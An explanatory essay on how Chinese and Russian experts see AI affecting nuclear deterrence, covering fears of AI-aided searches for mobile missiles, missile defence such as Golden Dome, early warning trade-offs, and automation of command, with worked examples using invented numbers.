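# Chinese and Russian views on AI and nuclear deterrence

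## What China and Russia mean by strategic stability, and who speaks for them

Chinese and Russian experts who write about artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear weapons mainly fear that the United States will use AI to find and destroy their countries' nuclear forces, and to shoot down the few missiles that survive. If that became possible, neither country could rely on the threat of retaliation to deter a nuclear attack, as both do now.

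### How deterrence by retaliation works

Under deterrence by retaliation, a state does not attack with nuclear weapons because it expects to suffer nuclear strikes in return. That expectation depends on the victim's second-strike capability, which is its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Counterforce means nuclear or conventional attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces and their command. A complete counterforce attack would take away the opponent's second-strike capability.

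Retaliation works only if some weapons survive, leaders learn of the attack, stay alive and get an order through, and the missiles get past the attacker's defences. Getting the order through depends on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors and links through which a state controls its nuclear weapons. NC3 includes early-warning satellites and radars, command posts, and the radio links to missile crews and submarines. An attacker who broke those links could stop launch orders from reaching the crews of undamaged missiles.

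Counterforce is hard because destroying almost all of an enemy's weapons may not be enough. Suppose an attacker must destroy 100 missile launchers and has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so at least one launcher would probably still be able to fire. Strategists call the attacker's doubt about destroying every weapon first-strike uncertainty, and a country with few weapons depends on it heavily.

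### The two forces in 2026

The figures below are estimates for January 2026 from Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

| | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | about 4,400 | about 620 |
| All warheads, including retired ones | about 5,420 | about 620 |
| Warheads on missiles or at bases with operational forces | about 1,796 | perhaps 34 |
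| Launchers for intercontinental missiles | 324 | about 475 |
| Missile submarines (and the missiles they can carry) | 13 (208) | 6 (72) |
| Bombers with a nuclear role | 60 | 20 |

Russia's stockpile is somewhat larger than the American stockpile of 3,700 warheads. About 1,800 of Russia's warheads are for non-strategic weapons, mostly shorter-range or defensive ones, and Russia normally keeps these warheads in storage. Of its 324 intercontinental missiles, 272 are Yars and Topol-M types, which it deploys in hardened underground silos and on road vehicles.

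China has more intercontinental missile launchers than either Russia or the United States, but far fewer warheads for them. About 320 of the launchers are new silos, and the US Department of Defense believes China had loaded more than 100 of these by 2025. Another 132 or so are road-mobile. China stores the vast majority of its warheads apart from their missiles. Kristensen and Korda estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that 34 are deployed.

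A rough calculation shows how much the difference in arsenal size matters. Russia has about 2,600 warheads for its long-range forces, and China has about 480 for missiles of intercontinental range. If an attack destroyed 95 per cent of each, Russia would keep about 130 and China about 24. If missile defences then stopped half of those, 65 Russian warheads and 12 Chinese ones would arrive. The percentages are invented, and the calculation overstates China's strength by treating stored warheads as ready to fire. But it explains why a modest American improvement in search or interception worries Chinese experts sooner than it needs to worry Russian ones.

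China had an even smaller force for decades. In *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, an essay for the Washington think tank Brookings, a Chinese technical expert recalls that the country once relied on "quantitative ambiguity", meaning that it did not disclose how many weapons it had, so no attacker could be confident of having destroyed them all. As American detection improved, secrecy about numbers was no longer enough, and China turned to mobile missiles and submarines.

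### From the 1990 definition to "complex strategic stability"

Strategic stability means that no nuclear power has an incentive to strike first. The usual reference is a joint statement by the United States and the Soviet Union of 1 June 1990 (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). In it, the two governments undertook to seek agreements that would "improve survivability, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and settle a suitable relationship between offensive and defensive weapons. They also agreed to work on reducing the number of warheads concentrated on single missiles. One or two attacking warheads can destroy a silo-based missile carrying ten, which gives an adversary a reason to attack it first and its owner a reason to fire it early. The two governments also listed an "unexpected technological breakthrough" among the possible causes of nuclear war, along with accident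 and miscalculation.

Cai Cuihong, a Chinese scholar of international relations, starts from the 1990 statement in a chapter of Saalman's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), the East Asian volume of a SIPRI series. She divides the Cold War concept into two parts. Crisis stability means that neither side would gain by firing first in a crisis. Arms race stability means that neither side can expect a lasting advantage from building more weapons, so the other need not hurry to match it. The volume uses SIPRI's definition of strategic stability, which is that countries are confident no adversary could undermine their nuclear deterrent by nuclear, conventional, cyber or other means.

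The Chinese and Russian governments want "strategic stability" to cover more than nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin signed a joint statement on the subject in Beijing on 25 June 2016, and their diplomats forwarded it to the United Nations with a *Letter, 8 July 2016, from China and the Russian Federation*. In the Chinese text (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2016), the two presidents object that the world habitually treats strategic stability as a purely military concept about nuclear weapons. They use the term for the condition of international relations as a whole. On the political side, they call on all states to follow the UN Charter's rules on force and to stay out of one another's politics. On the military side, they say states should hold their forces to the minimum that national security requires, and avoid build-ups and alliances that others might see as a threat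 and feel compelled to answer.

Yamaguchi Shinji (2025), in *中ロ「戦略的安定に関する共同声明」について*, a commentary for Japan's defence research institute, counts three such statements, from 2016, 2019 and 2025, and sees a resemblance to the older Soviet approach. (The 2025 one includes a line on military AI, as Interfax (2025) reported.)

SIPRI's definition already counts conventional and cyber weapons as possible threats to a deterrent. The 2016 statement extends stability to the whole relationship between states, of which the deterrent is one part. That makes the concept hard to test. Analysts can work out whether a new radar makes a first strike more tempting, but they have no similar way to establish whether one state respects another's legitimate interests. The breadth is also convenient for the two governments, which can call an alliance destabilising without showing that it endangers any nuclear weapons.

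Experts in both countries define strategic stability less uniformly than their governments do. Cai reports that Russian specialists tend to distinguish a narrow sense, in which strategic forces are roughly equal and neither side seeks a lasting advantage, from a broad one that also includes political and economic measures. The narrow sense suits a country with as many warheads as the United States, but by that definition China, with about a sixth of the American stockpile, has never had strategic stability. The Chinese expert writing for Brookings describes a similar split in China. A "holistic" school, influential among international-relations academics and foreign-policy practitioners, treats nuclear weapons as one factor among many. A "reductionist" school of technical and military scholars, to which the writer belongs, keeps to the 1990 idea of low incentives for nuclear attack and arms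 racing.

Cai is on the broad side. She argues that the nuclear stability of the Cold War has grown into "complex strategic stability", which involves many more states and extends from nuclear forces to conventional forces, technology and the way states behave. AI, in her account, acts on it by five paths:

- Empowerment of nuclear weapons: AI changes how well states can find, warn of, intercept, command and protect nuclear forces.
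- Enhancement of conventional forces: better sensors, faster command and autonomous weapons allow non-nuclear forces to threaten an opponent's deterrent.
- Penetration of strategic capabilities: AI spreads through the economy and society and shifts the overall balance of power.
- Behavioural risk: AI blurs conventional and nuclear war, makes armed action cheaper and makes intentions easier to misread.
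- Psychological anxiety: fear of falling behind feeds suspicion and arms racing.

She expects the effect to be negative in most cases, but thinks more accurate tracking of missiles might reassure both sides and better early warning might prevent a launch by mistake. The nuclear, conventional and behavioural paths on her list all bear on who might strike first, whereas the economic one would apply to almost any important technology. Vadim Kozyulin, a Russian specialist with a chapter in the same volume, uses the term in a sense closer to that of 1990. He worries that AI in missile defence, cyberattack, hypersonic and space weapons could open the way to military dominance or even a disarming first strike.

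Cai also expected China and Russia to be hit hardest because they relied mainly on mobile intercontinental missiles, which is no longer true of China. Kristensen and Korda date China's first silo-based DF-31 missiles to 2023, four years after she wrote, and just over a quarter of China's intercontinental missile launchers are now road-mobile. Silos have a different weakness, since an attacker knows where they are.

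### Where the evidence comes from

Neither government publishes much about AI in its own nuclear forces, so most of the evidence comes from experts. The largest body of it in English is from a two-year SIPRI project on machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) and autonomy, with funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The project produced volumes on the Euro-Atlantic region and East Asia in 2019 and on South Asia in 2020. Its final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, June 2020), drew on regional workshops in Sweden, China and Sri Lanka and a further workshop in New York.

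For the East Asian volume, SIPRI and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Chinese state research institute, held a workshop in Beijing on 6–7 September 2018. The participants were political, military, technical and academic experts from China, Japan, South Korea, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. They held panel discussions and worked through scenarios in small groups. Thirteen experts then contributed to the book, most of them by expanding their presentations.

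The European Leadership Network, a pan-European policy group, commissioned four bibliographies in 2023, on Chinese, Russian, French and British thinking about AI in nuclear decision-making. The US State Department's arms control bureau paid for the project. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) includes translated passages from Chinese journals and official papers beside the originals, so readers of Chinese can check the translations.

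Oleg Shakirov, a researcher formerly at Moscow think tanks, compiled the Russian counterpart, the European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023). He found two groups of writers that only occasionally overlap. One group writes in military journals and treats early warning, command and the upkeep of nuclear forces as technical matters, while the other writes about strategic stability and arms control in international-relations journals.

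Vasily Burenok, president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences, belongs to the military group. In a passage quoted in Shakirov's bibliography, he presents AI as one of the main avenues of scientific and technological progress. Karasev (2020), who writes about how AI and other information technology affect strategic stability, is outside that group, at the Moscow institute IMEMO. A warning from an institute like his is therefore weak evidence of what the officers who run Russia's missile forces believe or plan.

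The same caution applies to China. SIPRI's contributors wrote in a personal capacity, and they disagree. Another chapter translated from Chinese in Saalman's volume suggests that people have probably exaggerated AI's strategic role. Operational facts are mostly secret. SIPRI's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, which Saalman wrote in 2026, finds that China has released only limited official information on its nuclear command, control and communications. Even the number of weapons Russia has deployed has become less certain, because New START, the treaty under which Moscow and Washington declared their strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

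Much of the Chinese material also reaches English readers through very few people. Saalman edited the East Asian volume, translated Cai's chapter for it and co-wrote the final report. Fei Su co-wrote that report and the Chinese bibliography. Agreement among these works is therefore not fully independent evidence.

Chinese writers also draw on Western work. Su and Yuan quote two Chinese military analysts who follow an article by the Western scholar James Johnson. Cai, a Chinese scholar, writes that China and Russia "seem to believe" that the United States wants to use AI against their nuclear forces. Her source for this claim about Chinese and Russian beliefs is a 2018 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation.

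## The fear that AI will expose and defeat the retaliatory force

Li Xiang, writing in a personal capacity in Saalman's East Asian volume, makes the fullest Chinese case that AI could undo China's deterrent. He writes that the United States has more and better nuclear weapons, so China relies on a small force of mobile missiles that are hard to find. This force deters because an attacker cannot be sure of destroying all of it in a first strike, and Li describes how AI could remove that uncertainty.

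1. Software that recognises patterns in still images, much as facial recognition does, goes through pictures from satellites and long-range drones.
2. Over many pictures it reveals habits as well as objects: the rules by which China deploys its mobile missiles, the routes they take and the sites they launch from.
3. The United States can now expect to destroy the missiles in a first strike, so first-strike uncertainty disappears.
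4. China raises the alert level of its nuclear weapons to keep its threat of retaliation credible.
5. Both sides lean towards pre-emption, because each fears what will happen if the other moves first.

Li says this would follow once the United States could use AI effectively for the purpose, and does not claim that it already can. The fourth step, a higher alert, would probably mean joining China's stored warheads to their missiles and sending launchers out of their bases. American satellites might well detect this, and in a crisis officials in Washington could take it for preparation to attack.

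Chinese leaders might raise their nuclear forces' alert level if they merely suspected that their missiles were exposed, whereas an American president would want near-certainty before attacking those missiles. The fear could therefore start an escalation even if the technology never worked well enough to make a first strike sensible.

Li argues that AI would also make missile submarines easier to find and sink. It can help a navy collect and sort the sounds that submarines make, and unmanned underwater vehicles can then take a closer look. The one benefit he sees is that a navy that can recognise a missile submarine is less likely to sink one by accident during a conventional war and so start a nuclear one. But communicating under water is difficult, so commanders might be unable to recall an armed underwater vehicle in time.

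As evidence that the United States is moving this way, Li cites a 2018 request from the US Office of Naval Research for work on how changes in the ocean affect sound, including work with machine learning. His most specific evidence is a 2017 study in which R. A. Marcum and colleagues at the University of Missouri trained a neural network on 2,200 satellite images of surface-to-air missile sites. By Li's account, the network identified Chinese sites in 42 minutes with about 90 per cent accuracy, a task that would take a person nearly 60 hours.

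That is more than 80 times as fast. But the targets were fixed air-defence sites with a recognisable layout, and Li notes that the method had difficulty with camouflaged positions. The study is good evidence that software can quickly search a large area for conspicuous objects. It did not test whether software can find a missile truck that moves, parks under cover or shelters in a tunnel.

### How search and missile defence compound

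An attacker does not need to destroy every missile on the ground if it can shoot down the rest. Li expects AI to help with this too, by making missile defences better at recognising targets, calculating their paths and judging what damage an interceptor has done. Better damage assessment would save interceptors, because a defender who knows the first shot worked does not need to fire a second.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two capabilities combine. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers with one warhead each. The attacker finds some share of them and destroys 90 per cent of those it finds. Its missile defence can engage up to 22 of the surviving warheads and stops 75 per cent of those it engages. The fractions in the table are averages.

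| Launchers found | Launchers that survive | Warheads stopped | Warheads that arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | 16.5 | 38.5 |
| 80% | 28 | 16.5 | 11.5 |
| 95% | 14.5 | 10.9 | 3.6 |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of surviving launchers falls almost fourfold, but the number of warheads that get through the same defence falls more than tenfold. The defence does not have the capacity to engage all 55 warheads in the top row and stops only 30 per cent of them, but it can engage all 14 or 15 in the bottom row and stops 75 per cent. A defence that could never cope with a full-scale attack may therefore still matter a great deal after a first strike.

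Even so, the attacker could not count on escaping retaliation. Suppose it has a 95 per cent chance of finding each launcher, independently of the others. Each warhead then has about a 3.6 per cent chance of arriving, and the chance that none of the 100 arrives is about 2.5 per cent.

That result assumes that the attacker finds each launcher independently of the others, which is why Li's point about deployment rules matters. An attacker who learns one rule, for example that launchers always shelter in a certain kind of tunnel, may find many launchers at once. In an extreme case, the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding every launcher and a 5 per cent chance of finding none because the rule is wrong. It still finds 95 per cent on average, but the chance that no warheads arrive triples, to about 7.6 per cent. The attacker's risk of disaster also grows, since one time in twenty all the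 launchers survive and more than 80 warheads arrive. The defender can cause this by changing the rule without the attacker noticing.

### The Russian version

Russian experts write less about the search for mobile launchers and more about a range of weapons that might together disarm Russia. Kozyulin fears a disarming first strike with such a range of weapons. In Saalman's volume, he expects non-nuclear weapons to take over a growing number of strategic tasks. He thinks hypersonic weapons make nuclear conflict more likely. These weapons are hard to intercept because they fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight.

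He also describes "left-of-launch" missile defence, which uses cyberattack or electronic interference to defeat a missile before it takes off. The Russian government objects to the idea as well. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister responsible for arms control, pointed out in *Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov's remarks* (2020) that nothing had restricted missile defences since the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He criticised American plans to practise missile defence "by preemptively hitting adversary missiles on the ground", which is hard to tell apart from a first strike.

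Some Chinese experts share this worry. Alex Lewis Richter surveyed Chinese-language writing for the Jamestown Foundation in 2025 and found that they cite American cyberattacks on North Korea's nuclear programme as an example of what China might face.

President Putin approved Russia's current nuclear deterrence policy on 19 November 2024. The policy, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (Russian Foreign Ministry, 2024), lists ten dangers that nuclear deterrence is meant to neutralise. The technological ones include an adversary's missile defences, precise non-nuclear weapons, hypersonic weapons, unmanned combat vehicles, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, anti-satellite weapons and strike systems in space. AI is not on the list, though it could improve most of the listed weapons.

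Under another clause, Russia may use nuclear weapons if an adversary's actions against critical state or military infrastructure would disrupt the response of Russia's nuclear forces. In *Nuclear Doctrine and Strategic Stability*, an article for the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), the arms control expert Alexei Arbatov of the Moscow institute IMEMO says this clause probably refers to cyber or electronic attacks on the systems that control Russia's strategic forces. If so, an attempt to disable Russian missiles before launch could itself provoke a nuclear response.

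Dmitry Stefanovich, also of IMEMO, is less alarmed about missile defence. In *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* (*Russia in Global Affairs*, January 2025), he writes that missile defence has had limited success so far and that offensive weapons keep a general advantage, though he does not rule out a breakthrough. He expects militaries to use AI to analyse data from radars and from very large groups of satellites. He argues that no technology is stabilising or destabilising in itself, because the effect depends on how states use it and how others respond.

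That principle is hard to apply evenly. Stefanovich judges that Russia's own hypersonic weapons have so far been more of a stabilising influence, while the Russian government counts those of an adversary among the dangers. A missile that can evade defences strengthens a retaliatory force, but if it is also fast and accurate, its owner could use it to strike first.

Russian officials express considerable confidence alongside their warnings. At the Primakov Readings, a conference in Moscow, on 25 June 2024, a questioner asked Ryabkov whether Russia could ensure its nuclear security in an era of competition over AI. He replied that Russia's recent work on deterrence would "allow us to ensure our own security for decades to come", according to *Moscow nuclear ready for AI era* (2024), a Reuters report published in The Sun (Malaysia). According to TASS's *Available nuclear deterrents to ensure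 Russia's security for decades to come*, he added that Russia was still studying developments elsewhere and drawing conclusions.

A deputy foreign minister would have reason to say this whether or not it was true. But Arbatov, who does not speak for the government, reaches a similar judgement about the present. He writes that a first strike by Russia or the United States would not significantly weaken the other's retaliation, and would therefore be suicidal. He expects the American proposals for new forces to take decades to carry out. Russia could use that time to keep more submarines on patrol, maintain a mix of fixed and mobile missiles, and better protect its command systems. He still lists conventional strikes on nuclear forces and attacks on early-warning satellites among the trends that could erode stability.

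### Golden Dome

The fear has grown more concrete since President Trump ordered a new missile defence for the United States in January 2025. The system, now called Golden Dome, is to include interceptors in orbit, which could hit a missile soon after launch, before it releases its warheads and decoys. A large defence could make up for a poor search. If the defence in the worked example could engage 60 warheads instead of 22, an attacker who found only half the launchers would face about 14 arriving warheads instead of 38.5.

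According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the US missile defence system is meant to stop rogue attacks and "decapitation" attacks on the country's leaders. That aim falls well short of stopping a full Russian attack, but it would do little to reassure Beijing, because a defence against small attacks could also stop the few missiles China had left after a first strike.

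Many American experts doubt that Golden Dome can work. The physicists Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego published *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026) and, three weeks later, *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (2026). Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) likewise warns of an arms race without the promised protection. A system that doesn't work could still be destabilizing, because Chinese and Russian planners must decide years ahead what to build and are unlikely to stake their deterrent on an American failure.

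In December 2025, Ryabkov called Golden Dome serious but said that Russia had various ways to respond and need not copy it (TASS, *Russia's advanced weapons show its resolve to protect itself*, 2025). He said the nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile and the Poseidon underwater vehicle already strengthened Russia's position, and he did not think a new arms race was close.

Two Chinese academics, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao, were gloomier about American military AI in general. In *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* (2025), they argue that Washington is extending AI from conventional to nuclear weapons to keep its military superiority. They think this could provoke pre-emptive nuclear strikes in a crisis, and an arms race in which each side knows less about what the other can do. They want a global code of conduct and cooperation with the United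 States, but they also want China to improve its own ability to fight with AI, which American planners would presumably see as destabilizing too.

### Could AI find the launchers?

Cai, who shares Li's fear, conceded in Saalman's volume in 2019 that automatic target recognition and combining data from different sensors remained "extremely difficult". Image-recognition software has improved greatly since then, but some of the obstacles have little to do with software.

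Time is one obstacle to hitting a mobile launcher. Arbatov estimates that an American land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine-launched one 20. In 20 minutes, a launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could move 20 kilometres. The attacker must therefore predict where the launcher will be, or track it continuously and redirect the weapon in flight. Knowing the launcher's routes would help with prediction, and the large satellite groups that Stefanovich describes would help with tracking.

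False alarms are a further difficulty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 100 launchers among 9,900 other large vehicles, and that software classifies 90 per cent of each kind correctly. It would flag 90 launchers and 990 other vehicles, so only one alarm in twelve would be real. Analysts could remove many of the errors with repeated passes, radar and intercepted signals. But an accuracy that is impressive in a search for fixed air-defence sites would be far too low for a disarming strike.

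Chinese writers disagree about how much drones would threaten China's retaliatory force. Richter cites a 2021 article in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, which warned that drone swarms could get through layered air defences and destroy China's ability to retaliate. Others reply that drones with conventional explosives could do little damage to a hardened silo, and that launchers in mountain caves are hard to reach. Some Chinese analysts also think that cheap underwater drones could wait at the narrow passages submarines must use and follow the submarines from there, but sceptics doubt that any navy could deploy enough drones to cover the area.

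A country can also use AI to hide its nuclear forces. Li recommends it for concealment, deception, jamming and camouflage, and for planning missile routes around satellite passes. He also suggests quieter submarines with larger patrol areas, and missiles that carry better decoys. The defender has an advantage because it needs to save only a few missiles. But China cannot easily tell which of its launchers the United States has located, so even if better concealment makes them safer, China may remain just as afraid of losing them.

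### Does this fear drive China's build-up?

Many American and Chinese experts explain the growth of China's arsenal as an answer to improving American weapons. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment who moved from Beijing to Washington, disagrees. He accepts that better American missile accuracy, missile defence and surveillance have influenced Chinese thinking, but argues in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024) that they are unlikely to be the main cause, for four reasons:

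- American improvements have been gradual and fairly open. China did not expand its forces greatly after President Reagan announced his Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983, or after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, so a sudden build-up now is out of proportion.
- Silos are not the most economical answer to missile defence. Manoeuvrable missiles, better decoys and launches from poorly watched directions would all do more for the money.
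- Many of China's own nuclear experts did not expect the build-up and still do not understand its military purpose. Shortly before foreign researchers discovered the silo fields, senior experts were saying that the existing deterrent was largely credible.
- Chinese state media dismissed the silos as windmills, and officials later denied any significant expansion. If American weapons were the reason, the government could have said so and put pressure on Washington.

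Zhao instead points to the political value Chinese leaders have always attached to nuclear weapons. Deng Xiaoping said in 1988 that China would not have its international standing without them, and in 2016 Xi Jinping called them a "strategic pillar" of great-power status. According to Zhao, Xi believes a larger arsenal will change how Americans see the balance of power and make them accept peaceful coexistence with China.

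The best reply to Zhao is that gradual improvements in American weapons can have sudden effects. In the worked example, raising the share of launchers found from 80 to 95 per cent cuts the number of arriving warheads by more than two-thirds. A planner who expected such a drop in the 2030s would have to start building well before then. Silos also make sense against a first strike, as Zhao himself allows. An attacker that assigned two warheads to each of China's 320 or so new silos would need about 640 for those alone. Chinese experts may have been surprised because they had little part in the decision. Zhao reports that Xi has sidelined the traditional nuclear experts and given the armed forces more freedom, so military planners may have had technical reasons that they did not share.

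This reply makes technical vulnerability a plausible cause of the build-up, but it explains the official denials less well than Zhao does and gives AI no special role. He mentions better American surveillance, especially from space, as only one of several things that could make Chinese weapons more vulnerable. Golden Dome cannot have prompted the silos either, because China began building them years before Trump's order. If the motives are as political as Zhao believes, an American promise not to use AI against Chinese missiles would probably do little to slow the build-up.

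## Early warning, command and autonomous nuclear weapons

Missiles that survive an attack deter an attacker only if leaders can learn of the attack and order a reply. Saalman reviewed 904 Chinese-language technical and strategic texts on AI and autonomy and found much concern about early warning. She writes that American military analysts often worry about false positives (alarms when there is no attack), while Chinese analysts worry much more about false negatives (real attacks that their warning systems miss). She finds similar misgivings in Russia. The Chinese worry stems from fast, stealthy American weapons such as Conventional Prompt Global Strike, a programme for hitting distant targets quickly without nuclear warheads.

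### Missed attacks and false alarms

A warning system can reduce false alarms by accepting more missed attacks, or the reverse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software gives each day's sensor readings a score. Scores average 0 on quiet days and 4 during an attack, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Officers choose the score at which the alarm sounds.

| Alarm sounds at | Attacks missed | False alarms |
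|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | one every two years |
| 2 | 2.3% | 8 a year |
| 1 | 0.1% | 58 a year |

Better software could reduce both missed attacks and false alarms. If it raised the average score of an attack to 6, an alarm set at 3 would miss only 0.1 per cent of attacks and still give only one false alarm every two years. But a government that mainly feared missed attacks might set the alarm at 2. It would then miss almost no attacks but have eight false alarms a year, as many as with the older software.

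Saalman argues that China wants to respond faster because it doubts that it would see a disarming strike coming. In this account, that encourages China to automate parts of its command system and perhaps to adopt launch on warning, which means firing missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands. Automation and haste then make China more likely to act on a false alarm. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) adds that fear of falling behind in AI could be enough to push a state towards launch on warning.

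When Saalman wrote, the middle of this chain rested partly on what she called "allegations" about Chinese launch on warning. She also thought that most uses of AI in her texts, such as fault detection and simulation, were not destabilising in themselves, and that better awareness might calm Chinese fears. The evidence for a faster posture is stronger now. China's 2015 military strategy called for "rapid response", and its 2019 defence white paper left the phrase out. Its arms control white paper of November 2025 lists rapid response among the capabilities of China's nuclear force, according to SIPRI's 2026 survey. In December 2025 the US Department of Defense assessed that China's large radars and infrared satellites allow it to launch a counterstrike before the first American warhead detonates.

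That is an American judgement about a capability, and China would have to fit its stored warheads to their missiles before it could launch much of its force on warning. Launch on warning would also be hard to reconcile with China's no-first-use policy, because a launch in response to a false alarm would be a first use.

To guard against false alarms, the US military requires confirmation of an incoming ballistic missile from two different kinds of sensor, usually satellites and radars, before retaliating. China has built both kinds. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) concludes that China probably doesn't require both to confirm an attack, but acknowledges that Chinese secrecy rules out high confidence. Researchers with ties to the Chinese military are instead working on software that combines data from many sensors into a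 single assessment.

In the invented example, merging is clearly better for a planner who fears false negatives. Suppose China had two independent sensors, each with its alarm set at 2. If it acted only when both alarms sounded, false alarms would fall from eight a year to about one every five years, but the share of missed attacks would double to 4.5 per cent. Software that added the two scores could keep false alarms just as rare and miss fewer than 1 per cent of attacks.

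The merged alarm is worse when a sensor breaks. In this example, one faulty sensor with a score of 5 would set it off even if the other showed nothing, whereas the two-sensor rule would prevent the alarm. Such a fault occurred in 1983, when the Soviet satellite warning system showed an American attack and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. Software that merges data can still let officers see each sensor's readings, and Richter and Tom would count separate assessments for each type of sensor as a sign that China had a safeguard.

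### Strategic time pressure

Kozyulin expects faster analysis to change who makes decisions. In Saalman's volume, he uses the term "strategic time pressure" for a process in which software analyses military data faster, leaders have to decide faster, and armed forces hand more of the work to machines. In the first of his three stages, a commander tells the software what to do at every step. In the second, the commander sets the steps and the software works out how to complete them. In the third, the commander gives only an objective, such as securing an area.

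Kozyulin compares the result to stock trading, where people set priorities and programs make thousands of trades a day. A future commander might sit at a control board, choose one of several scenarios compiled by AI, and press the start button, leaving the rest to machines. He presents this as a hypothetical about warfare in general and does not show that any country plans to control nuclear weapons this way.

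A person would still make the choice at such a board, so a government could truthfully say that it had kept human control. The value of that control would depend on whether the commander could tell when the software was wrong. The American political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites experiments on this by Linda Skitka and colleagues. People who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its bad advice even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it. The problem could be worse in nuclear warning, because developers have no large set of real attacks to train the software on and must rely on simulations.

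Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that AI in early warning could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate, and Horowitz makes the same point. If a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive, analysing the warning takes 8 and getting an order to the launch crews takes 7, leaders have 5 minutes to decide. Software that cuts the analysis to 3 minutes gives them 10. But if the adversary then deploys missiles that arrive in 12 minutes, leaders have only 2, even with the new software. Kozyulin's warning is most convincing where both sides are speeding up at once.

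### Entangled forces and networks

Even a warning system that works perfectly may not show an attack's purpose when nuclear and non-nuclear forces, sensors and networks are mixed, because an attack on one may look like an attack on the other. This mixing, called entanglement, is a problem with or without AI. In 2017 the Carnegie Endowment published *Entanglement*, a volume of Russian and Chinese perspectives on the subject.

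In a war over Taiwan, American forces might bomb a Chinese radar because it helps direct conventional missiles. If the radar also provided warning of nuclear attack, Chinese leaders would lose part of that warning. They could not be sure whether the United States wanted to stop the conventional missiles or to blind China before a nuclear strike. Leaders who already feared missing an attack would be more likely to assume that a nuclear strike was coming.

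China's command arrangements make this plausible. China's Rocket Force has both conventional and nuclear missions. SIPRI cites research for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American organisation, which found that nuclear launch orders would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission, the top command, to the launch units. But the joint theatre command posts, which also direct conventional operations, are to collect and analyse early-warning data. An attack on those posts could therefore damage nuclear warning even if it left the nuclear chain of command intact.

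Weapons can be as ambiguous as networks. China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Richter and Tom quote a Chinese expert who wrote in the *Global Times* in 2022 that nobody can tell which kind of warhead an American Tomahawk cruise missile carries in flight. The expert added that this might force countries to consider using nuclear weapons pre-emptively. In *Is It a Nuke?*, the physicist James Acton argues that confusion before launch could be even more dangerous, because it can last much longer and gives states time to take steps they could not take in the minutes before a missile lands.

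The Jamestown Foundation's 2025 survey cites analysts at China's National University of Defense Technology who fear that AI-enabled cyberattacks could paralyse nuclear weapons systems before the victim could identify the attacker. They think this would increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons in a crisis, especially for a country with a launch-on-warning posture. Other Chinese analysts recommend making networks more redundant, which would reduce the pressure even if the victim could not quickly identify the attacker.

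### What Chinese experts want from AI

Chinese experts nevertheless see a good deal for AI to do in their own nuclear command, control and communications. Su and Yuan quote a Chinese analysis that lists three ways of combining AI with nuclear weapons:

- Intelligence and decision support: AI compares data from different sources to identify a nuclear attack faster and more accurately, and predicts where an enemy may deploy its nuclear weapons.
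- Command and control: AI improves the systems that direct nuclear forces.
- Autonomous strike: launchers with more autonomy can carry out more of an attack by themselves.

These uses carry very different risks, because software that sorts satellite data leaves the decision to people, while a launcher that can act by itself might not. Predicting where an enemy keeps its nuclear weapons is also something Chinese experts fear the United States will do.

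The experts in the Jamestown survey mostly discuss using AI to support human decisions. They want it to screen incoming data, separate real warnings from false ones and suggest responses to commanders who might otherwise have too much information to act on. They also describe how this could fail. An adversary could learn how a model weighs evidence, then hide or display forces to mislead it. Fake recordings of political or military leaders could deceive intelligence agencies. There may also be too little good data to train a reliable model. In Saalman's volume, the Japanese contributor Arie Koichi mentions a reported Chinese project to give nuclear submarine commanders an AI adviser.

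Some Chinese experts think AI could make nuclear forces safer. In 2018 a study from Tsinghua University argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when countries do not trust each other. An academic at Dalian Maritime University suggested in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and help monitor arms control agreements. But the Tsinghua study also warned that competition could force countries to deploy unsafe systems.

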